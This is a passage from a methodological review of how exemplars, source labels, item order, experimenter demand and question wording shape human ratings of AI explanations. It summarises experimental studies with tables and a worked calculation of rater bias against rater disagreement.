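Raters who see a scored example may use its score as an anchor. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested this with 77 crowd workers in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. Each worker read 50 short Reddit conversations and rated the replies of three chatbots for readability and coherence. They could enter any number as a rating.

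The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions. Some saw a reference reply to each conversation, with a score of 100 for both qualities, and others saw none. Within each group, some answered both questions on one screen and others answered them one at a time. The researchers measured consistency between raters with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency.

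| Questions | Reference reply | Mean rating | Consistency on readability | Consistency on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one screen | No | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| On one screen | Yes | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One at a time | No | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One at a time | Yes | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference reply raised the mean rating by 14.0 points (about a third of the distance to 100) when both questions shared a screen, and by 7.8 points (about a fifth) when they did not. On the shared screen, readability rose by 18.2 points and coherence by 9.9.

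Consistency improved in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the other, which was readability when people answered one question at a time. The largest gain was for coherence in the same condition, where raters without a reference hardly agreed. Santhanam and colleagues had defined coherence only as relevance to the topic and context of the conversation, while their definition of readability mentioned fluency, grammar and repeated words. The reference may have helped most when the written definition gave raters little guidance.

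Novikova and others had recommended reference replies because they made ratings more consistent. Santhanam and colleagues suspected that the raters agreed more because they had all anchored on the same number. Their results fit that suspicion, but a more favourable interpretation is that the reference gave raters a shared unit, which is a legitimate use of an example. On a scale with no fixed ends, 60 means nothing until someone says what 100 is. Without a reference, each rater has to invent a unit, so even raters who share an opinion will give different numbers.

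The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the reference reply and its score always appeared together. Ratings went up, even though seeing a good reply next to a chatbot's might be expected to make the chatbot look worse. This suggests that the score had some influence, but only a condition that showed the reply without a score could confirm it. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and planned a further study to separate the effects of the reply and the score.

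The results also pool the three chatbots' ratings, so they do not show whether the reference changed which chatbot was rated highest. For explanations, the safest inference is that a reference scored 100 could alone account for a ten-point difference in average scores between two studies.

### Learning what to look for

To test whether worked examples make people more accurate, researchers need a task with known answers. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked each participant to read five stories, news articles or recipes and judge whether a person or a machine had written each one. The machine-written text came from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The 390 people who received no training were right 49.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

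Another 1,170 people received one of three short forms of training:

- Instructions told them to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- Examples gave them three practice texts. After each guess, they saw the right answer and an explanation of the clues.
- Paired examples showed them the same practice texts, each next to a text from the other source with the same opening.

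Accuracy was 52% with instructions, 55% with examples and 53% with paired examples. Only the examples produced a statistically significant gain overall, of about a quarter of a standard deviation. With examples, accuracy rose from 48% to 57% for stories, from 51% to 53% for news and from 50% to 56% for recipes, but none of these gains was statistically significant on its own.

The examples changed how people judged the texts more than how often they were right. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons participants gave in samples of 150 comments. The share about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. People had evidently understood what the researchers wanted them to notice. They also became more confident, choosing "definitely" in about 65% of answers, up from 50%, but were right only five percentage points more often.

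Agreement between participants was a poor guide to accuracy. It never exceeded 0.11 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The highest value came from people who read stories after receiving instructions, and they were right exactly half the time. People who read stories after seeing examples agreed less, at 0.06, but were right 57% of the time.

Far more capable models have replaced GPT-3, so this experiment is out of date as a test of whether people can recognise machine writing. It still shows that three examples may help raters very little when the difference they are meant to teach is faint. For instance, an example can direct raters' attention to factual errors, but that doesn't help much if the next text has none.

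Examples had a much larger effect in a task where the difference was visible. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked 864 people (156 workers at professional labelling companies and 708 crowd workers) to outline surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. Each person received one of three sets of slides: a minimal text (168 words), a longer text with more detail and counterexamples (446 words), or a version of the longer text with pictures (961 words).

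The longer text made no significant difference, even though professional labellers had told the researchers in a survey that comprehensive descriptions improve their work. The pictures reduced the number of severe errors at all five labour providers, by between 14% and 52% compared with the longer text. An error was severe if someone missed an instrument entirely or outlined something else. The odds of a severe error were 0.37 times as high with pictures as with the minimal text.

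However, once people had found an instrument, they outlined it no more accurately with pictures than with the minimal text. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. This suggests that the pictures taught people what counted as an instrument but did not improve their drawing skills.

The pictures may account for most of the improvement, but some could come from the extra information in the version with pictures, which had more than twice as many words as the longer text-only version and covered more rare cases. The comparison was also limited to one set of images, and Rädsch and colleagues always tested the three versions in the same order, though with different people and at least ten days between them.

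A follow-up study, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), compared better instructions with a common alternative, having experienced staff check and correct the work. With either of the more detailed sets of instructions, checking left the median accuracy score unchanged at two of the four companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions, especially with pictures, improved the work far more. The checkers used the same instructions as the labellers, so they had no better standard for correcting the work.

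Rating an explanation is probably somewhere between spotting an instrument and spotting GPT-3's writing in how easily examples can teach it. An example can easily show raters whether a reason mentions the release date, but "insightful" is harder to demonstrate because two researchers might choose quite different examples of it.

### Practice with correction

Clark and colleagues gave people three chances to learn, but longer practice seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant judged 17 pairs, not counting three attention checks. One group was told after each pair whether they had been right, while the other received their results only at the end.

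In a study by Milička and colleagues, immediate feedback significantly improved people's accuracy and made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. The researchers did not tell anyone which clues to use, so the feedback group had to find their own, and their improvement is hard to explain as copying the researchers' ideas.

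Experience outside the laboratory may have a similar effect. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), people without such experience recognised articles by language models at about chance level, while five experts were highly accurate with no further training. Five is a small sample, and frequent users may differ from other people in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a brief set of examples teaches raters much less than long exposure does.

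Psychologists who study job appraisals have much more evidence on practice with correction. In frame-of-reference training, managers or students learn to judge employees by a common standard. The trainer defines each aspect of performance and describes behaviour that would earn high, medium and low scores. Trainees then rate a fictitious employee, often shown on video. They compare their scores with those of experts, and the group discusses why the scores differ.

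Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that this training makes ratings more accurate. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports their average gains as 0.83 standard deviations in Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) and 0.50 in *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). The 2012 analysis drew on more than four times as many studies, so its estimate is the better one. That estimate is twice the gain that Clark and colleagues' examples produced, though the tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison. Roch and colleagues also found that the training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others.

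Results vary between studies. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared several training programmes among 85 students and 42 employees. A programme that combined frame-of-reference training with lessons on the aspects of performance increased people's knowledge of the subject, but the people whose ratings came closest to the experts' had also been trained in observation and common rating errors. Each student group had fewer than 20 members, so the study may have missed smaller effects.

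Frame-of-reference training combines definitions, examples, practice and feedback, so its success does not show which part works. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated the parts and compared them with a control group. Practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. Teaching raters about the standard made them agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

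Reading a standard may not be enough to teach raters how to apply it. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* studied search dog handlers who rated how well dogs searched, and reports that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some of them. It suggests that they might benefit from seeing and discussing examples of each level. A researcher who prints two scored explanations above a rating form also gives raters a standard but no practice in using it.

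### More agreement, less accuracy

McCusker and Hauenstein's raters agreed more without becoming more accurate. Accuracy can also fall while agreement rises, and a small calculation shows how.

Suppose an explanation deserves a score of T under the criterion that the researcher has in mind. Each rater gives it T + b + e, where b is an error that all raters share and e is a personal error. The personal errors average zero, are independent of one another and have a standard deviation, or spread, of σ. As with the misplaced ruler, averaging the scores of n raters doesn't remove the shared error. The mean squared error of the average is

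b² + σ²/n.

An exemplar with too generous a score can make raters agree more closely while making their average much less accurate. For example, if five raters have seen no exemplar, share no bias, and have individual errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the mean squared error of their average is 0² + 1.0²/5 = 0.20. If the exemplar halves that standard deviation to 0.5 but makes them all rate 0.8 points too high, the mean squared error rises to 0.8² + 0.5²/5 = 0.64 + 0.05 = 0.69.

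The number of raters affects which panel does better:

| Number of raters | Mean squared error without the exemplar | Mean squared error with the exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

A single rater is slightly more accurate with the flawed exemplar, because one person's idiosyncrasies add more error than the shared bias. With five raters, the exemplar improves accuracy only if the bias it introduces is smaller than about 0.39 points. With 100, almost any bias adds more error than the exemplar removes by reducing disagreement. A misleading exemplar therefore does the most harm in studies with many raters, where averaging already reduces the effect of disagreement.

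The calculation changes if the researcher only wants to know which of two explanation methods is better. Suppose five raters score each method and their personal errors are independent. Without the exemplar, the mean squared error of the difference between the two averages is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. If the exemplar raises both methods' scores by 0.8, the bias cancels and the error falls to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The exemplar then makes the comparison more precise, even though it made the absolute scores less accurate. But if the only exemplar is a written reason, it could easily raise the scores of written reasons by 0.8 and leave those of highlights unchanged, which would make the error 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74.

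Researchers can calculate agreement from the ratings, but they can't see b, so they may be tempted to revise instructions until raters agree. *LazyReview* (2025), which labelled lazy arguments in reviews of scientific papers, refined its guidelines over several rounds, using agreement between annotators as a guide. In the third round, the researchers kept the guidelines fixed and added an example of each category. Low agreement and low annotator confidence in the first round were good reason to think the original guidelines were ambiguous. Higher agreement later would not show that the categories, or the examples chosen to represent them, were right.

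Some appraisal training teaches raters to avoid errors such as leniency and the halo effect. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that this training reduces those errors but can also make ratings less accurate. For example, a rater who has learned to distrust a row of high marks may lower one even when the employee deserves them all.

### When a shared standard is what the study needs

All this assumes that T exists independently of the exemplars, which is often not the case. In the appraisal studies, "accurate" means close to the experts' scores, so frame-of-reference training counts as successful if it teaches people to rate as the experts do. This is circular only if the experts' judgment is in doubt.

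A prescriptive study needs its raters to share a standard. If it measures how often written reasons cite a fact that is missing from the source, all raters need to count the same things as facts. If one rater counts "the album was a success" as a factual claim and another treats it as opinion, the average of their ratings has no clear meaning. A worked example that settles the case removes a difference the study isn't meant to measure. A company that wants labellers of preference data to follow one policy gives them example comparisons for the same reason.

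A shared standard also helps when each explanation has only one or two raters, as in the first row of the table, or when different people rate different parts of a large collection. Without it, an explanation's score would depend heavily on who rated it.

In a descriptive study of how convincing people find an explanation, T is the public's average opinion, so a worked example that pulls everyone's rating 0.8 points away from T introduces the same kind of error as in the calculation. Researchers can still show how the form works with an example from another subject, such as a rated restaurant review, whereas a scored explanation would influence the opinions they are trying to measure.

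## Do the stated source, the order of items and the researcher's apparent wishes matter?

Raters notice more about a task than its criteria and examples. The form may name the author of an explanation, several bad explanations may come before the good ones, or the wording may reveal which method the researcher invented. Any of these could change a score even when the explanation and the criteria stay the same.

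### Human and AI labels

A label can make people more forgiving of bad reasoning. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, which saw the same material under different labels:

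| Label on the comments | Mean rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. The "human" label therefore shrank the gap between sound and flawed reasoning from about 1.4 points to about 0.5.

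People rated unlabelled fallacies about as harshly as those labelled "AI", so prejudice against AI doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the "human" label made them less critical. The two groups whose labels put a human first also finished faster, taking 25 minutes on average, about three minutes less than the others. Without the unlabelled group, the same ratings would have looked like prejudice against AI.

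Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments and labels to three language models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The label made little difference to the models' ratings, although some models were stricter than others.

A written reason is a short argument, so raters who believe a person wrote it may overlook its flaws. A study that compares a sound explanation method with a flawed one would then underestimate the gap between them.

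Ratings of financial advice may follow the same pattern. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated experts' advice above AI advice on eight of ten qualities. Labelling AI advice "Expert" raised its overall quality rating by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label, while ratings of experts' own advice changed little across labels. However, the main tests of whether the effect of labels depended on the kind of advice were not significant.

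Elsewhere, the label mattered much less than the true source. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) assigned 500 people to see material labelled either "AI" or "human". After setting aside the study's other effects, the label accounted for 4% of the remaining variation in ratings of overall quality, while the true source accounted for 31%. The label's effect did not differ significantly between human and AI material, so it seems to have shifted ratings of both by a similar amount.

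Even a modest effect of source labels can reverse a close comparison. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), three raters compared each pair of texts, one written by a person and one by an AI. Without labels, they chose the AI version 51% of the time for rephrased passages, 55% for summaries and 51% for persuasive texts. Once the texts had labels, raters favoured the one marked "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

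A source label may also matter more when the instructions ask raters to judge the author than when they ask them to judge the text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that people are often more sceptical of a text if they learn that an AI wrote it. But in one of the experiments, people who learned this thought the source was less competent and still rated the quality of its advice the same.

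Participants also have to believe the label. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), 50 people learning to program received feedback that supposedly came from a human teaching assistant, and 23 of them didn't believe it. If a label has little effect, the source may not matter, or many participants may not have believed the label. Nahar and colleagues' result held among participants who correctly identified the label they were shown, but people can remember a label without believing it.

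### Empty explanations from people and machines

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no new information, for example "We removed this comment because it had to be removed." Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite two experiments as evidence that such explanations work when they involve a person but not when they involve a machine. They summarise one, by Liu, as finding that the explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had provided them.

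*In AI We Trust* (Liu, 2021) varied the stated origin of a system's rules, not who provided the explanation. In the experiment, 491 people used a website that claimed to be an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. Some were told that humans had made the system's rules, and others that the system had learned its rules from data. Each participant received a real explanation, a placebic one or none. An AI made the decisions in every condition. Liu reports that explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust, through different mechanisms for the two kinds of system.

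The other experiment, by Lee and others, involved 384 people and a news website where either a person or an AI had removed readers' comments. According to Shymanski and colleagues, placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but did not help AI moderators, while real explanations reduced suspicion of political motives only when the moderator was an AI. The label named whoever had removed the comments, which is again different from naming the explanation's author.

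The moderator's identity does not always matter either. Wang and Kim (2023) asked 478 people about the removal of hate speech, and the participants found the decisions equally trustworthy and acceptable whether an AI, a human or both together had made them.

These experiments leave open whether an empty explanation works only when a person is said to have written it. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the explanation's stated author and keep the decision and the decision-maker the same.

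### Assuring raters that an explanation is correct

Researchers sometimes tell participants that the explanations are correct. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) recruited 17 people through personal contacts to compare two ways of explaining the behaviour of automated homes and offices. In one scene, a meeting room was locked. The causal explanation was that it was before 8:30 a.m., and the counterfactual explanation was that the door would have been open at a later hour. Before each of the six scenes, the researchers reminded participants that all the explanations were factually correct.

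Participants did not clearly prefer either causal or counterfactual explanations. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also last more often. On five-point scales, they rated causal explanations higher for language (4.24 to 2.94) and counterfactual ones slightly higher for content (3.65 to 3.53).

Because of the assurance, raters no longer had to judge whether the time of day was the real cause, whether the explanation fitted what they had seen, or how far to trust the system. A rater who suspected a faulty lock had no reason to rate the explanation lower. Raters still had to judge whether the explanation was easy to read, whether it was useful if true, and which kind they liked better.

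This is a sensible choice for a study of preferences, because it stops doubts about accuracy from affecting ratings of style. But the ranking applies only where both kinds of explanation are equally likely to be right. If one method is wrong a third of the time and the other almost never, users will care about a difference that these raters had no reason to consider. Trapp and colleagues had no group without the reminder, so their study can't show how much it changed the ratings.

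### Good explanations before bad ones

Nourani and others (2021) reported that people who see a system fail early may distrust it for the rest of the task, while people who see it succeed early may become careless. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested the idea again with 713 people who corrected a model through its explanations.

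Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face. A box on each photograph supposedly showed which part had led an AI model to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

In the first experiment, 359 people each judged the same 40 images, and the box was correct on 60% of them. The model improved from 40% correct in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, declined from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The order made almost no difference to how well people placed the box. Average overlap with the true position was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were also nearly identical, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 on a seven-point scale.

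One small effect appeared. When the box was wrong and the image was difficult, people who had seen many early mistakes stayed less close to the model's box, with an overlap of 0.19 compared with 0.24 in the other two groups.

The second experiment had 354 new participants and split the task into two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from users' corrections, and all groups judged the same second set. Their agreement with the model in that set was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, and the model's earlier accuracy had no significant effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

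Order mattered much more in an experiment on shopping. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. They gave their opinion on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

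The regression results imply the following average shifts in opinion towards the AI summary, for people with an average prior rating:

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Seeing the AI summary first more than doubled the influence of a negative summary, but the order made little difference to the influence of the reviews. When summaries and reviews were pooled, people moved 0.25 points further towards what they read if the AI summary came first, and their intention to buy moved 0.22 points further. Positive summaries may have had less effect because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product, leaving less room on the scale for their ratings to rise.

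The contrast between the two studies could be due to what participants were able to check. In the photograph study, they could see whether the box surrounded a face, however often the model had been wrong before. Shoppers couldn't test the camera or the dog leash, so they had to rely on what they had read. This explanation also fits the one clear order effect in the photograph study, which came from difficult images that participants were less able to judge by eye.

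The shoppers also formed a single opinion from two pieces of information about the same product. In the photograph study, participants judged each image separately, and earlier images were relevant only as evidence about the model, so first impressions had less opportunity to affect later judgments.

The form of the answer is a weaker explanation. Participants in Pesenti and colleagues' study moved a box under time pressure, with a chance of a £10 bonus for correct answers, which is very different from giving an attitude rating. But they also rated their trust, and those ratings didn't change with the order either.

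Raters of explanations can be in either position. Someone who checks highlights against a short text is like the participants with the photographs, if the right highlights are fairly obvious. Someone who reads a fluent reasoning trace about an unfamiliar medical question and then a critique of it is more like the shoppers, so reversing the order of the trace and the critique might well change the score.

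Asking raters whether the order influenced them is unlikely to show whether it did. In Wang and colleagues' study, the AI summary moved people's opinions more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%.

### What raters think the researcher wants

Demand effects occur when participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers to help. For example, a rater who notices that the instructions describe one explanation method in unusual detail might give that method an extra point. A scored reference may affect ratings partly because raters infer from it what scores the researcher expects.

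In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) proposed deliberately adding strong hints about what the researcher wants, since no study can remove every hint. In a rating study, the researcher would tell one group that high ratings are expected and another that low ratings are expected. If the accidental hints in the ordinary task are no stronger than these messages, the average rating people would give without any hints should lie between the two groups' averages.

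We can work out the worst case for a comparison in the same way. Suppose written reasons average 3.5 and highlights 3.2 in the ordinary task, and the messages can move either average up or down by 0.1. At worst, accidental hints raised the average for written reasons by 0.1 and lowered the one for highlights by 0.1. Without those hints the averages would be 3.4 and 3.3, so written reasons would still lead. If the messages can move each average by 0.2, the worst case is 3.3 against 3.4, and we can no longer tell from the study which method people prefer.

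De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks from experimental economics and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that would be 0.13 points. The study had 19,000 participants, mostly from Mechanical Turk, according to the World Bank blog post *more experimenter demand effects*.

Demand had a larger effect when the same people answered both with and without a message. The study's *Online Appendix* reports results for the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. A message encouraging higher giving raised it by 0.51 standard deviations, and one encouraging lower giving reduced it by 0.38. After the first message, 180 of 266 people moved in the requested direction and seven moved in the opposite one.

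Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, asked whether hints about what researchers expect change a study's conclusions. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. The differences between experimental conditions stayed the same. Even offering people money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently change these differences.

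De Quidt and colleagues measured how much experimenter demand could shift participants' answers, whereas Mummolo and Peterson measured whether it changed the difference between conditions. A wish to please that raised every score equally would therefore not show up in Mummolo and Peterson's results.

### Do these results apply to paid raters?

Paid raters have a stronger reason than most survey respondents to give the answer a researcher seems to want. People who commission work on Mechanical Turk can reject it, and a worker's approval record affects which jobs they can get later. Pesenti and colleagues, who recruited through a similar service, accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98%.

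This alone doesn't make the reassuring results irrelevant, because most of de Quidt and colleagues' participants worked under the same system. Mummolo and Peterson's payments are even more like the reward a rater might expect for giving the "right" opinion, and they had no consistent effect.

Unlike people answering a survey about politics, raters of explanations often have reason to fear losing pay for an honest opinion, because employers commonly check ratings against an answer key or against other raters. A rater who suspects that the employer prefers long written explanations may score them highly to be safe. Raters can also learn what the employer wants from having their work accepted or rejected over hundreds of items, feedback that a single message in a survey cannot provide.

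Raters also usually see several explanation methods, which makes it easier to guess what the study is comparing. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss worries about demand effects when the same people answer repeatedly. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this conclusion is based on six experiments with relatively professional survey respondents. This may matter less here because paid raters are also experienced, but none of those experiments asked participants to score rival explanations.

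Inattention could also explain some of the reassuring results. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) describes Sood's suggestion that demand effects look small because many online participants don't read closely enough to notice what the researcher wants. If so, selecting careful raters, as Chiang and Lee did, would reduce random errors but could make demand effects larger.

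Demand effects on explanation ratings are therefore probably small when raters see one method, give an opinion and are paid regardless. They could be larger when raters compare methods and believe that their pay depends on choosing correctly. A researcher could test this by telling some raters which method the study favours, and separately varying whether raters expect their work to be rejected for unusual scores.

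## Does a high rating mean that the explanation helps?

The question on a rating form is part of the instructions. A researcher can ask people whether an explanation satisfies them, have them predict what the model will do next, or have them solve a problem using the explanation. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another, so the choice of test can decide which explanation method looks best.

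### Predicting the AI's answer or giving your own

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments in which changing the question reversed people's preferences. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, with explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The explanation was a set of four similar meals for half the photographs and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half.

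In the first experiment, 183 people saw each meal's actual fat content and answered the question "What will the AI decide?" In the second, people judged for themselves whether the fat content was above a certain level, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar meals (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
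| Trust with ingredient lists (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Preferred similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists, although the lists left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either kind of explanation.

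Buçinca and colleagues think that mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decision had to study the explanation, and they found the lists more demanding, so they preferred the similar meals. People making their own decisions could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely, but this small group, mostly graduate students, may simply have had different tastes.

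The two main experiments also differed in pay and in whether people saw the true fat content, so the question may not explain the whole reversal. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Empty explanations as a baseline

Many studies compare an explanation only with no explanation, so any benefit could come from the explanation's content or merely from its presence. Comparing it with an empty (placebic) explanation can separate the two.

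The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and others, which Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For requests to copy only a few pages, 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

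Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with an app that recommended meals. They asked 30 people, in three groups of ten, to plan a diet for their mother. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, in which the app asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third got real explanations of how the app would use those details. Median trust ratings were mostly higher with either kind of explanation than with none.

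The explanations may have affected choices too. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although participants knew that the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people did in each of the other groups. With ten people per group, these results are only suggestive.

### The chess study

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared satisfaction and performance in chess. The participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, knew the basic rules. The puzzles featured two tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Each puzzle had a single correct sequence of two moves.

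Participants first had up to ten practice puzzles. After a wrong move, a chat assistant recommended the best one. What else it told them depended on their group:

- The first group received no explanation.
- The second received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew from the recommendation.
- The third received an "actionable" explanation, which they could apply to later puzzles, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

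Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help, and earned a bonus for solving them with few mistakes. Finally, they rated their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. Three measured satisfaction with the practice, three satisfaction with the assistant, and three "explanatory power", or how much the explanations had helped them understand.

The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and few moves:

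score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds).

A perfect two-move solution in 50 seconds, for example, would score 1/√100 = 0.10.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| People who answered the survey | 29 | 32 | 35 |

People given actionable explanations did significantly better on the test than people given placebic ones (p = 0.024). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both kinds of explanation had the same effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The average score was what a perfect solution would earn if it took 30 seconds for the actionable group and 48 seconds for the placebic group.

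The survey did not detect this advantage. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504), satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.851) or explanatory power (p = 0.213). Shymanski and colleagues had also predicted that placebic explanations would satisfy people more than no explanation, but found no significant difference. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

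The performance result is also limited because actionable explanations did not significantly improve test scores compared with no explanation. The researchers also excluded attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which reduced 371 test attempts to 208. This could have hidden failed attempts, but it removed 43% or 44% of attempts in every group, so it probably didn't create the difference in performance. The similar exclusion rates suggest that actionable explanations made successful attempts more efficient without making success more common.

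The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. "This forks the king and rook" explains why the move is good without describing how the chess program found it. The test scores therefore measure how useful the explanations were for learning, not how faithful they were to the program's process.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between placebic and actionable explanations. This does not establish their conclusion that the two satisfied people equally, because a study with few participants can easily miss a real difference. If individual satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of one point, then with 32 people in one group and 35 in the other, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the group averages is about half a point either way. Even if the two groups' averages were identical,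 true average satisfaction could still differ by nearly half a point.

To show that two averages are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference they would ignore, then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

Shymanski and colleagues used such tests in a December 2025 follow-up with 189 people and a different task. Participants chose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. In a placebic explanation, they read that filing at 70 produced the most benefits for this person. An actionable one also included the advice that people with long lifespans should file later, because their monthly payments would be higher.

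On the test, people who had received actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was significant. For the ratings, the researchers treated differences of less than half a point on the seven-point scale as negligible:

| Rating, placebic against actionable | p-value for a difference | p-value for equivalence | Result |
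|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant | 0.843 | 0.048 | Equivalent |
| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.451 | 0.253 | Undecided |
| Explanatory power | 0.091 | 0.416 | Undecided |

Only satisfaction with the assistant passed the equivalence test, and it passed narrowly. Actionable explanations scored 0.23 and 0.30 standard deviations higher on the other two measures, so people may have noticed some of these explanations' advantage.

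The wording of the statements may explain why one satisfaction rating was more closely related to test errors than the other. "I enjoyed the AI agent" is about a pleasant experience, and satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to people's test errors (correlation −0.07). "The practice section prepared me well for the test section" is more about usefulness, and satisfaction with the practice was higher among people who made smaller errors (−0.39). However, people answered the survey after seeing their test results, so those who did well may have inferred that the practice had worked.

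People sometimes notice poor explanations. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them. An explanation that looks wrong may put people off, whereas "This move is the most advantageous" is true and gives them nothing to object to.

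### Conclusions the explanation does not support

People can understand everything an explanation shows and still read too much into it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied this with a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One kind of explanation was a chart of how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score. Another was a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

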